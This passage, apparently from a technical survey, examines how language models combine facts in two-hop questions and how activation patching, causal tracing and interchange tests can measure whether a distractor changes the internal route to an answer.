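The overall scores are low mainly because filtering left an unbalanced dataset. The bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166. The country results show that models can combine facts without an obvious shortcut, but these results come from a small set of questions about a few relations, such as national anthems and country codes. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of all questions correctly, so it could combine the facts in most of the questions it had failed.

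Yang and colleagues also built an unfiltered dataset with nearly the same mix of relations, and average composability was about three times as high on it as on the filtered one. Shortcuts are probably the reason, but pairs of names that never appear together may also involve more obscure people, and a model might recall facts about them less reliably inside a longer question.

Filtering can also remove questions that a model can answer without the first relation. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues shortened "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to "The spouse of Imagine is" and dropped the question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono". This detects a direct link between song and spouse without access to the training text. Together with a check that removed the subject, it left between 70,334 and 74,056 of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model.

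### Evidence that models use the bridge entity

Excluding known shortcuts makes it more likely that the model took the expected route, but this is only indirect evidence. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the bridge entity inside LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

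To study the first hop, they took the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it to word scores the way the model normally does after its last layer. This technique, the logit lens, gives a score for the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at each layer. They checked whether the score was higher than in a prompt about another song, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, it was higher in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model, where chance is 50%.

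The second hop required an intervention. If s(x) is the score of the bridge entity when the stream is x, they moved x slightly in the direction that raises this score fastest:

x′ = x + α∇s(x)

They then checked whether the model's output became more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three models in order of size, where chance was again 50%. Larger models therefore recalled the bridge entity more often but were no better at using it.

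Both hops succeeded together in up to 46% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 25% by chance. If the hops succeeded independently, at their separate rates of 71% and 64%, both would succeed in about 45% of cases, so the combined figure adds little evidence that one hop feeds the other. The combined rate also varied widely between kinds of question. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it was above 64% for 12 of the 52 kinds. Yang and colleagues note that other pathways may contribute to the answer and may matter more than the one they measured.

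Biran and colleagues traced the order of the steps in six models using Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the activation represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, when the bridge entity was readable at the subject's last token, it first appeared there at layer 7.7 on average. The answer first appeared at the prompt's last token at layer 16.9 on average. Blocking attention between these positions, along with other checks, indicated that information passed from the first to the second mostly in the middle layers. This supports the view that the model finds John Lennon in early layers and Yoko Ono in later ones.

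It also suggests that the model can fail by finding the bridge entity too late, because the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second hop. The table compares correct answers with failures on questions for which the model knew both facts.

| Model | Bridge entity found (correct / wrong answers) | Average first layer (correct / wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 |
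| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 |

The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes for LLaMA 3 8B, LLaMA 3 70B and Pythia 12B. In the other models the difference was tiny or reversed, so lateness is unlikely to be the only cause of failure. In most of the models, the bridge entity was readable nearly as often in failures as in successes.

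Biran and colleagues tested the explanation by copying an activation from a later layer back to an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to finish the computation. This "back-patching" produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had answered incorrectly, depending on the model and token position. But a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. The result shows that extra layers can help, but a fixed choice of layers would presumably correct fewer answers.

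### Testing with invented facts

Researchers can rule out most shortcuts by teaching a model facts that don't exist anywhere else. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included 450 such pairs of linked facts along with two-hop questions about them, to teach the models to combine facts. For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on two-hop questions about those pairs.

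The models recalled the separate facts, and they did well when they could write out their reasoning. When they couldn't write it out, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could measure answer probabilities for two of the models, and for both, the correct answers were no more probable than answers shuffled between questions.

They then tried to force the layer-by-layer route on Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into its early layers and the second facts into later ones, so that both lookups could happen in the right order. Accuracy stayed around chance, which suggests that wrong order wasn't the only obstacle. If it were, facts stored at random depths should already have given about 50% accuracy, and this arrangement should have removed the problem. Extra training to make the model represent the bridge entity at layer 10 also failed, because what it learned didn't carry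 over to new questions.

The result changed when one of the two facts was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without written reasoning. It had never seen the person together with the answer, so this is strong evidence that it can combine two separately learned facts. Accuracy was also above zero when both facts were invented but appeared together in one training document or in the prompt. The prompt version included distractors, which matter for later comparisons.

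Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent "Hay" in one form as the output of the first fact but need another form to look up the second. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) provides some support from models trained on changed facts. Models trained with three methods that did not directly adjust the bridge entity's representation answered 36% to 45% of two-hop questions when that representation mostly resembled the new entity, and 14% to 24% otherwise. The same study applied the logit lens to facts that Qwen2.5-7B could answer. The lens ranked the right entity in its top ten for 78% of these facts where the model stated it, but for at most 0.1% at the bridge position in layers 8 to 26. A tester who relied on the lens alone could mistakenly conclude that the bridge entity was missing.

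### When the expected order fails

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how a model can form the bridge entity and then fail to use it. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Its two-hop training questions drew on 95% of those facts, and the remaining 5% appeared only on their own. The model eventually answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95%. When the second fact came from the 5%, its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it knew the fact and had formed the bridge entity by layer 5.

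Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and the layers above that point only pass it to the output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from a bridge entity. Consistent with this, a linear formula predicted the final activations from those at layer 5 very well for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions. When they made the upper and lower halves of the model share weights, accuracy rose to 97% on questions where only the second fact came from the 5%, and to 84% where both did.

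*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure with questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?". For a held-out group of people, models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday separately, but mostly could not answer the combined question.

These failures matter for a route test because finding Kenya in the middle layers does not show that the model used it. A distractor could leave that representation intact but cause the model to answer through a shortcut, and a test that looked only for Kenya would miss the change. The expected route should therefore include how altering the bridge entity affects the answer.

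The steps also do not always appear in the expected layer order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops. They compared the first layers at which they could read the bridge entity at the subject and the answer at the end of the prompt. For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was first readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, as expected. For four-hop questions the order reversed, with the first bridge entity at layer 5.6 on average and the answer at layer 4.2.

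Among individual questions that the model answered correctly and for which both items were readable, the answer became readable strictly before the other item in 37.2% of 258 two-hop questions, 46.0% of 185 three-hop questions and 69.8% of 116 four-hop questions. Information can only travel from the subject to the end of the prompt by passing into a later layer, so an answer that is readable at layer 4, for example, can't depend on something that forms at the subject at layer 6.

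There are two other possible explanations. The bridge entity may have been present earlier in a form that Patchscopes could not read, or Patchscopes may have produced a common name by chance. Chance matches are a particular risk here because one in an early layer is enough to change the recorded order. The average reversal for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out unlikely outputs.

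They also disrupted activations to see which ones affected the answer. In GPT-J-6B, disrupting early layers at the last few tokens lowered the correct answer's probability more than disrupting the subject did. In Llama 3 8B, disrupting the last tokens had much less effect than disrupting the subject. An early trace of the answer therefore seems to matter more in GPT-J-6B, the weaker model, and the 37.2% shouldn't be read as the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered by a shortcut.

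Even so, a test that required the bridge entity to appear before the answer would fail more than a third of those two-hop questions with no distractor present. Testers should record the order in which the two appear without the distractor as a baseline. Reversals are evidence of a changed route only if they are more common with the distractor than with neutral filler.

### Two paths to the same answer

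Liu and colleagues describe the model's answer as the combined result of several paths, chiefly a hop-by-hop path and a direct one. In simplified form:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop-by-hop) × P(answer | hop-by-hop) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other paths

A transformer carries out the same computation every time it runs on a given prompt, and several paths can add to the answer's score at once. The formula therefore doesn't describe a random choice of one path.

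Lindsey and colleagues found an example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". To trace the computation, they built a replacement model that used 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons. Many of these features represent recognisable concepts. They then graphed how the active features affected each other and the output.

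In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features raised the score for Austin. A shortcut that went directly from Dallas to Austin, skipping Texas, was active in the same answer as this two-step path.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. The intermediate step can therefore control the answer, but the direct path may still have mattered, since strong enough California features could outweigh its contribution to Austin.

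The example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The example shows that the two paths can coexist in a production model, but not how common this is or how much each path usually contributes.

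*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also reports both kinds of processing and finds that a model's accuracy is only weakly related to which one it uses. That depends largely on how the model represents the subject and the answer. When the same shift leads from subject to answer across a task, the model tends to use the direct path. A tester may therefore be able to predict which tasks will favour the direct path, but can't tell from accuracy whether a model used it.

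A single chain of steps is therefore too narrow as the expected route for many questions. Suppose that, without a distractor, the two-step path adds 3 points to Austin's score and the direct path adds 1. With a distractor, the two-step path adds 1 and the direct path adds 3. The total is still 4 and both paths are still active, but the two-step share has fallen from 75% to 25%. A test that checked only whether the Texas step was present would miss the change. In a real model, the contributions may not simply add up, because later layers can respond to the combination of the two paths.

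The expected route can instead be a set of acceptable paths, or a mixture with an expected share for each. A set suits a question that a model can answer in more than one sound way, such as finding Mira's country by her name or by following a pointer to it. A mixture suits the Dallas question, where the paths run together. In either case, the tester should say in advance what each possibility predicts:

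| Route | Weaken the Texas representation | Replace Texas with California |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step path only | Austin loses most of its advantage | The answer becomes Sacramento |
| Direct path only | Austin's score hardly changes | The answer stays Austin |
| Both paths | Austin's score falls partway | Sacramento gains, but Austin keeps some support |

The statement must also rule out some results, because if it allows any path in any proportion, every result will count as stable. For the Dallas question, a tester could predict that without a distractor, the two-step path will supply most of Austin's advantage, and that adding the distractor will reduce that share no more than adding neutral filler does.

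## Measuring the route with causal tracing and activation patching

To test a prediction about the route, an experiment must change one part of the model's computation and leave the rest alone. Activation patching does this by saving an activation from one run and writing it over the matching activation in another. Causal tracing and the interchange test are both forms of activation patching.

### Three runs and a recovery score

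Patching starts from two prompts with different answers, such as the Mira question and a version set in Japan:

> Mira lives in Kenya. The capital of the country where Mira lives is

> Mira lives in Japan. The capital of the country where Mira lives is

The researcher then runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Kenya prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
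2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Japan prompt, for which the answer is Tokyo.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Japan prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The rest of the model runs as usual.

If the answer moves back towards Nairobi, the patched activation carried information that distinguishes Kenya from Japan and that later layers use. "Clean" means only that the prompt is unaltered, so both prompts can contain a distractor.

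The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the model's score for Nairobi minus its score for Tokyo. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, turn it into a recovery score:

Recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. Recovery is then (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the preference for Nairobi. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a negative score means it pushed the model further towards Tokyo.

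One patch reveals little by itself. As *PatchLens* (2026) notes, researchers usually sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs. This produces a map of where patches affect the output. Comparing the maps with and without a distractor tests whether the route is stable.

Some high scores on such a map are trivial. If a researcher overwrites the residual stream at every position in one layer, the rest of the patched run repeats the clean run, so recovery is always 1. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids this by patching only the last token before the model's choice. Even then, recovery in the last few layers will be close to 1 whichever route the model uses, because it has mostly computed its answer by that point.

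### Restoring and corrupting test different things

A researcher can also patch in the other direction, by copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not mirror images. Restoring (clean into corrupted) tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the answer back. Corrupting (corrupted into clean) tests whether it is necessary for keeping the answer. They illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed into a third:

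| How A and B combine | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| Either one is enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

The Mira question needs both a country and a relation. If the corrupted prompt asks for Japan's currency, restoring Kenya alone should give the Kenyan shilling rather than Nairobi. The Dallas question may be closer to the second row, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had both a two-step path through Texas and a direct path to Austin. If either path alone could produce Austin, corrupting the Texas step would have little effect, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use that step. Backup components, which take over when another component fails, can mislead a tester in the same way.

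A distractor can make this worse. Suppose both paths work until the distractor weakens the direct one. Corrupting the Texas step will now break the answer, even though that step hasn't changed. A tester who used only corrupting patches might report that the two-step path had grown stronger. It is therefore worth patching in both directions, with and without the distractor.

Liu and colleagues used corrupting patches in their work on layer order. They added random noise to the subject, then copied the resulting activations one at a time into the ordinary run and measured how much the correct answer's probability fell. The small effect at the last tokens in Llama 3 8B could therefore mean that those activations did not matter, or that other activations carried the same information.

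### What to corrupt, what to measure and how finely to patch

Patching detects only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Different changes to the Mira prompt therefore trace different parts of the route:

| Change to the prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| "Kenya" becomes "Japan" | Where the model represents the country |
| "Mira" in the question becomes a name that appears nowhere else | Where the model looks up who lives where |
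| "capital" becomes "currency" | Where the model represents what the question asks for |
| All of these change | Most of the components involved, but not what each one does |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete.

Which words researchers corrupt can determine which components they find. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary".

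A researcher can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words. When they patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with word swaps. Noise also seemed to disrupt the model's internal mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, the name movers normally gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58, but with noise their attention was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a word swap (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word swaps where possible.

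They also prefer logit difference to probability, which can't fall below zero. In their word-swap experiment, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patches could barely lower it. As a result, measuring probability revealed only one of the two heads that work against the correct answer, while measuring logit difference revealed both. Probability is a particular problem when comparing conditions, because a component's effect on it depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 points to an answer's score, which could raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. If a distractor changes the starting probability, a component that does the same thing in both conditions will appear to have changed.

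Logit difference can overstate recovery. In the corrupted run the model favours Tokyo, so a patch that only damages the computation may bring the two scores closer together. If such a patch moved the logit difference from −3 to 0 in the earlier example, recovery would be 3/8, or about 0.38, although the patch restored nothing. Checking the Nairobi and Tokyo scores separately reveals this. With a distractor, it also makes sense to record Lima's score but keep Tokyo in the formula, so that the measure is the same in both conditions.

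Researchers can also patch the whole residual stream at one position, the output of a single head or MLP block, or a few neurons. Path patching is finer still, because it changes only what one component receives from another. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream and then narrowing down. Patching several adjacent layers together can exaggerate a peak. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects of the same layers patched one by one.

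### Causal tracing and its limits

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They first ran the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and it predicted "Seattle". They then added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. Then they repeated the noisy run but restored one activation to its value from the normal run. The resulting increase in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's indirect effect.

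Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the model's answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. At that token, MLP blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks recall facts about the subject, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

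The location of the peak can change with the wording of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced differently worded versions of the same fact in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Peak layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
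| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

These are a few examples from a demonstration of a software tool, and Benz and colleagues say the variability needs deeper study. They also found that the results for each fact tended to fall in a similar region of the model. The results may vary because the curve is fairly flat, so a small change can move its peak. Zhang and Nanda found only a weak peak at layer 15 when they restored MLP layers one at a time.

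A shift in the peak from layer 16 to layer 20 after adding a distractor would be weak evidence that the route changed, because rewording alone can cause a shift that large. It is better to compare whole curves than just their peaks, and to include several wordings of each question in every condition.

Averaging causal tracing results over questions can hide differences in how a model reaches its answers. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, note that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. They sorted prompts for GPT-2 XL into exact recall, heuristics such as the name cue, guesswork, and ordinary text with no fact to complete. Causal tracing gave a different pattern for each group. Only exact recall had a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's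 last token. For guesswork, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, while no position was decisive for heuristics. Results for Llama 2 7B and 13B supported the same conclusions.

Saynova and colleagues then averaged the results for 330 recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses, and the familiar middle-layer peak returned. A researcher would have drawn a conclusion from this average that two thirds of the sample did not support. They suggest that the recall prompts may dominate the average because the model is more confident about them. The problem may affect real datasets too. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts from Meng and colleagues' dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and judged 510 likely to depend on heuristics and 365 too obscure for the model to have memorised.

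A distractor could therefore make the model guess many answers it would otherwise recall, while barely changing the average trace. Tracing each question separately, or at least each kind of question, makes such a change easier to see. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the four groups from the traces of individual prompts. Its accuracy was 72% to 78%, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. Single traces contain useful information about the route, but they are too unreliable to label every question correctly.

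### The interchange test

Causal tracing shows where restoring information helps, but a researcher who has stated an expected route can make a sharper prediction with an interchange test. The researcher patches in a state from a run with a different intermediate value and predicts the new answer in advance. For the Mira question, the researcher takes the state that represents Japan from the run on the Japan prompt (the donor) and writes it into the run on the Kenya prompt. If the model uses that state to determine which country's capital to name, the answer should change from Nairobi to Tokyo. Random damage might also change the answer, but it would rarely produce Tokyo.

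If the patch is too early, the country has not yet reached that position, and if it is too late, the donor state already contains "Tokyo", so the patch carries over the answer instead of the country. One solution is to reword the question as "The country where Mira lives has a capital called" and patch at "lives". The state at that token can't depend on "capital", which comes later, so the model still has to look up the capital after the patch. As a related precaution in their eight-layer transformer, Zhang and colleagues took the state for the second relation from a question with a different answer, so that a correct prediction had to depend on the patched bridge entity.

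To test the effect of a distractor, the researcher runs the whole procedure once without "Jonas once visited Peru", once with it, and once with neutral filler in its place. The donor prompt contains the same added sentence as the prompt that receives the patch. These invented figures show a result that accuracy would miss:

| Invented example | Distractor-free | Neutral filler | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
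| Correct answers without a patch | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| After the patch: Tokyo (success) | 88% | 86% | 41% |
| After the patch: still Nairobi | 7% | 9% | 52% |
| After the patch: another answer | 5% | 5% | 7% |

The last three rows cover only questions that the model answered correctly in all conditions. Between the distractor-free and distractor prompts, accuracy falls by only 2 points but interchange success falls by 47. The filler accounts for 2 of those points and the distractor's content for the other 45. In most of the failed interchanges the model still answers Nairobi, so with the distractor it often reaches the right answer without depending on the patched state.

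This result wouldn't show whether the model now uses a more direct path or carries out the same steps in other layers or at other positions. Sweeping the patch over layers and positions can help separate these explanations, because if a step has only moved, a patch somewhere else should have an effect. Distinguishing a lookup of Mira from the only-country shortcut still requires the separate patch with an unknown name.

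Success rates can also exaggerate a change, because each answer counts as either a success or a failure. Suppose the patch moves the logit difference (the score for Nairobi minus the score for Tokyo) from 4 to −0.5 without the distractor, and from 5 to 0.5 with it. The first patch succeeds and the second fails, but both lower the difference by 4.5. Reporting the average change in logit difference alongside the success rate helps prevent this mistake.

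### Real interchange results

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran interchange tests on two-hop questions without distractors. One prompt was "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". In an entity patch, they replaced the representation of France at the last token with one of China and checked whether the answer became "Renminbi". In a relation patch, they replaced "official currency" with "capital" and checked whether the answer became "Paris".

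| Model | Entity patch succeeded | Relation patch succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 85.35% | 56.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.29% | 55.40% |

The entity results are strong evidence that the state at the last token can control the second hop in these models, but, as in the Dallas example, they don't rule out an additional direct path. The relation patches failed almost half the time, perhaps because the models spread information about the relation over several positions or had already combined it with the entity. We therefore can't assume that patches succeed nearly 100% of the time without a distractor. A 50% success rate for relation patches with a distractor would be nearly the same as the rate without one.

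Yao and colleagues also studied why a model fails two-hop questions when it knows both facts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they could read the bridge entity at the last token in 67.8% of correctly answered questions. They could do so in 59.8% of failed questions whose second hop the model could answer in another context, and in 17.7% of those whose second hop it failed in every context they tried. In that last group, copying the bridge entity from the end of the first hop to the end of the prompt usually helped more than strengthening it where it was. A distractor might keep Kenya from reaching the end of the prompt or make its signal too weak to use.

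In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) show that the effect of a patch can depend heavily on its position. They trained a three-layer transformer on short arithmetic problems, with six extra positions where it could compute before answering. In problems with one intermediate result, they could read that result from the model's state at all six positions. But swapping in the state from a problem with a different intermediate result changed the answer mainly just before the six positions and at the first two, and the effect soon disappeared after that. A researcher who patched only a late position would have concluded that the model did not use the intermediate result.

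Controls help to show that a patch works because of its content:

- Take the donor state from another prompt with the same country, such as "Aiko lives in Kenya". The answer should stay Nairobi. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) used this control on ten-step chains of facts, in a model that runs the same layers several times. Replacing the whole state with one for the same entity from a different context preserved the answer in 98.33% to 99.52% of cases.
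- Replace the state with random numbers of the same overall size. In *Context Is King* (2026), real patches changed the answer as predicted every time, while random ones did so at the chance rate of 14%.
- Patch the same number of heads from outside the proposed circuit, or use the right heads with an unrelated donor prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) credits the circuit only if the real patch beats both controls.

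The first control is especially useful with a distractor. If the answer changes even when the donor also represents Kenya, the patch is disturbing something other than the country, so a low success rate may be weak evidence about the route.

### What the distractor complicates

Adding context before a question shifts the question's tokens, so they no longer line up by position with those in the original prompt. If "Jonas once visited Peru." adds five tokens, a question token at position 10 moves to position 15. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) therefore matches tokens by content. It adds a trained prefix of m positions to logic problems and pairs token i in the original prompt with token i + m in the longer one. The prefix has no counterpart in the original prompt, so the study never patches it.

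Prompts can also differ in length within one condition, for example because one country's name takes more tokens than another's. Researchers have handled this in several ways:

| Method | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only prompts of equal length | *What's in a Name?* (2026), on real and invented drug names, kept 168 matched sets | Discards data and may favour common names |
| Line up names by their last tokens | *Context Is King* | Leaves the first tokens of a longer name unpatched |
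| Match section markers and estimate the positions between them | *Temporal Preference Concepts* | Works best with rigid templates |
| Label spans with the same role in each prompt | Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* | Someone has to define the roles |

For short questions like Mira's, keeping only prompts of equal length is simplest.

Matching the tokens doesn't guarantee that a patched state means the same thing in its new prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a state can record where an item is rather than what it is. In one of their examples, a model retrieves "tea" from the fourth group in a list, but changing the stored position from four to two makes it retrieve "jam". The same thing could happen with Mira if the donor prompt lists its facts in a different order:

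> Receives the patch: Mira lives in Kenya. Jonas once visited Peru. The capital of the country where Mira lives is

> Donor: Jonas once visited Peru. Mira lives in Japan. The capital of the country where Mira lives is

| What the patched state carries | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The country, Japan | Tokyo |
| "The country in the second sentence" | Lima |
| "The country that goes with Mira" | Nairobi |
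| A pointer to the word "Japan" | Unclear, because "Japan" is not in the prompt |

If the model answers Lima or Nairobi here, it may still be following the expected route, because the patch may have come before the model turned a position or a name into a country. The last row matters even when the facts are in the same order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a pointer fails when the token it points to is absent from the new prompt. If a distractor makes the model rely on pointers until a later layer, an interchange test at a fixed layer could fail more often even though the model still retrieves Mira's country and then its capital. Patching at several layers can reveal this, because the test should succeed more often once the patched layer contains the country itself.

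Patching can also put the model in a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r. If a patch combines the horizontal coordinate of one state with the vertical coordinate of another, the result can be as far as 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a hidden pathway that gives the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

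Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such false successes. They planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on ordinary test prompts, and switching them off revealed which patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of how far a patched state lies from natural ones did worse than chance (AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46), because the false successes tended to lie closer to natural states. A check on later layers worked much better when individual neurons left their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

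In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches showed signs of depending on activity outside the normal range of individual neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task. That method searches for a working patch after the researcher has excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. So simple patches between similar prompts are probably safer than patches that an algorithm has optimised to succeed.

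A patch across the two conditions is riskier than one between similar prompts. Suppose a researcher copies the state at the end of the distractor-free prompt into the run with Jonas. The copied state comes from a prompt with one country, but the later layers can also draw on tokens about Peru. The model may never produce that combination when it runs normally. If the patch fails, the researcher can't tell whether the two conditions use different routes or whether the mixture disrupted a route they share.

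### Measuring within each condition

It is better to measure the route separately within each condition and then compare the results. The Kenya and Japan prompts should both contain the distractor, both contain the filler, or both have no added text, so that every patch stays within one condition and the two prompts differ only in the country. The comparison is interchange success or recovery with the distractor, minus the same measure with the filler. Turning whole maps of these measurements into a stability score is a further step.

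This approach needs more runs. With 200 questions, a 32-layer model and three token positions, there are 96 patches for each question in each condition, or 57,600 patched runs across the three conditions. Adding the same-country control doubles that to 115,200. A sweep over all 20 tokens of a short prompt would need 384,000 runs before any controls. This is practical for models with a few billion parameters and short prompts, but much less so for large models with long distractors. A researcher can save computing time by finding the important layers and positions on a separate set of questions, if that set includes prompts with distractors. Without them, the search may miss a step that the distractor has moved.

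It also leaves fewer usable questions, because the model has to answer both the Kenya and the Japan version correctly in all three conditions. If the model got each of these six answers right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, about 53% of the questions would remain. Errors tend to fall on the same hard questions, so the real loss should be smaller.

Recovery scores can also hide a change in a patch's effect, because each condition has its own denominator. If a patch moves the logit difference by 6 out of a possible 8 without the distractor, and by 3 out of a possible 4 with it, recovery is 0.75 both times, although the effect has halved. Reporting the raw changes beside the recovery scores would show this. Recovery also becomes unstable when the possible change is close to zero. *What's in a Name?* excludes cases where the probabilities in its two reference conditions differ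 by 0.1 or less, and a similar rule for logit difference would help.

Finally, measuring within each condition can show that the distractor changed how the answer depends on the country, but not which activations carried the distractor's influence. Patching across conditions is better suited to finding those activations. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* copies activations from the run without the prefix into the run with it, and measures how much of the prefix's effect disappears. Copying the activations at all the original prompt's tokens removed substantially more of the effect than copying those at only the logic problem or only the final token. The prefix's influence therefore seems to have acted through many positions at once, which a researcher who patched only the last token would have missed.

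## Scoring how far the route moves

Patching every component in one condition produces a map of effects, with one number for each component. A stability score is a single number that measures how similar two such maps are, usually one with filler and one with the distractor. Each score is insensitive to some differences between the maps, so different scores can lead to different conclusions about whether the route moved.

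An invented example makes this easier to see. A researcher corrupts six components one at a time and records how far the logit difference falls:

| Component | Suspected role | Effect with filler | Effect with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up Mira's country | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| B | Carries the country to the end of the prompt | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| C | Retrieves the capital | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| D | Finds the first country mentioned | 0.4 | 1.5 |
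| E | Unknown | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| F | Unknown | 0.1 | 0.3 |

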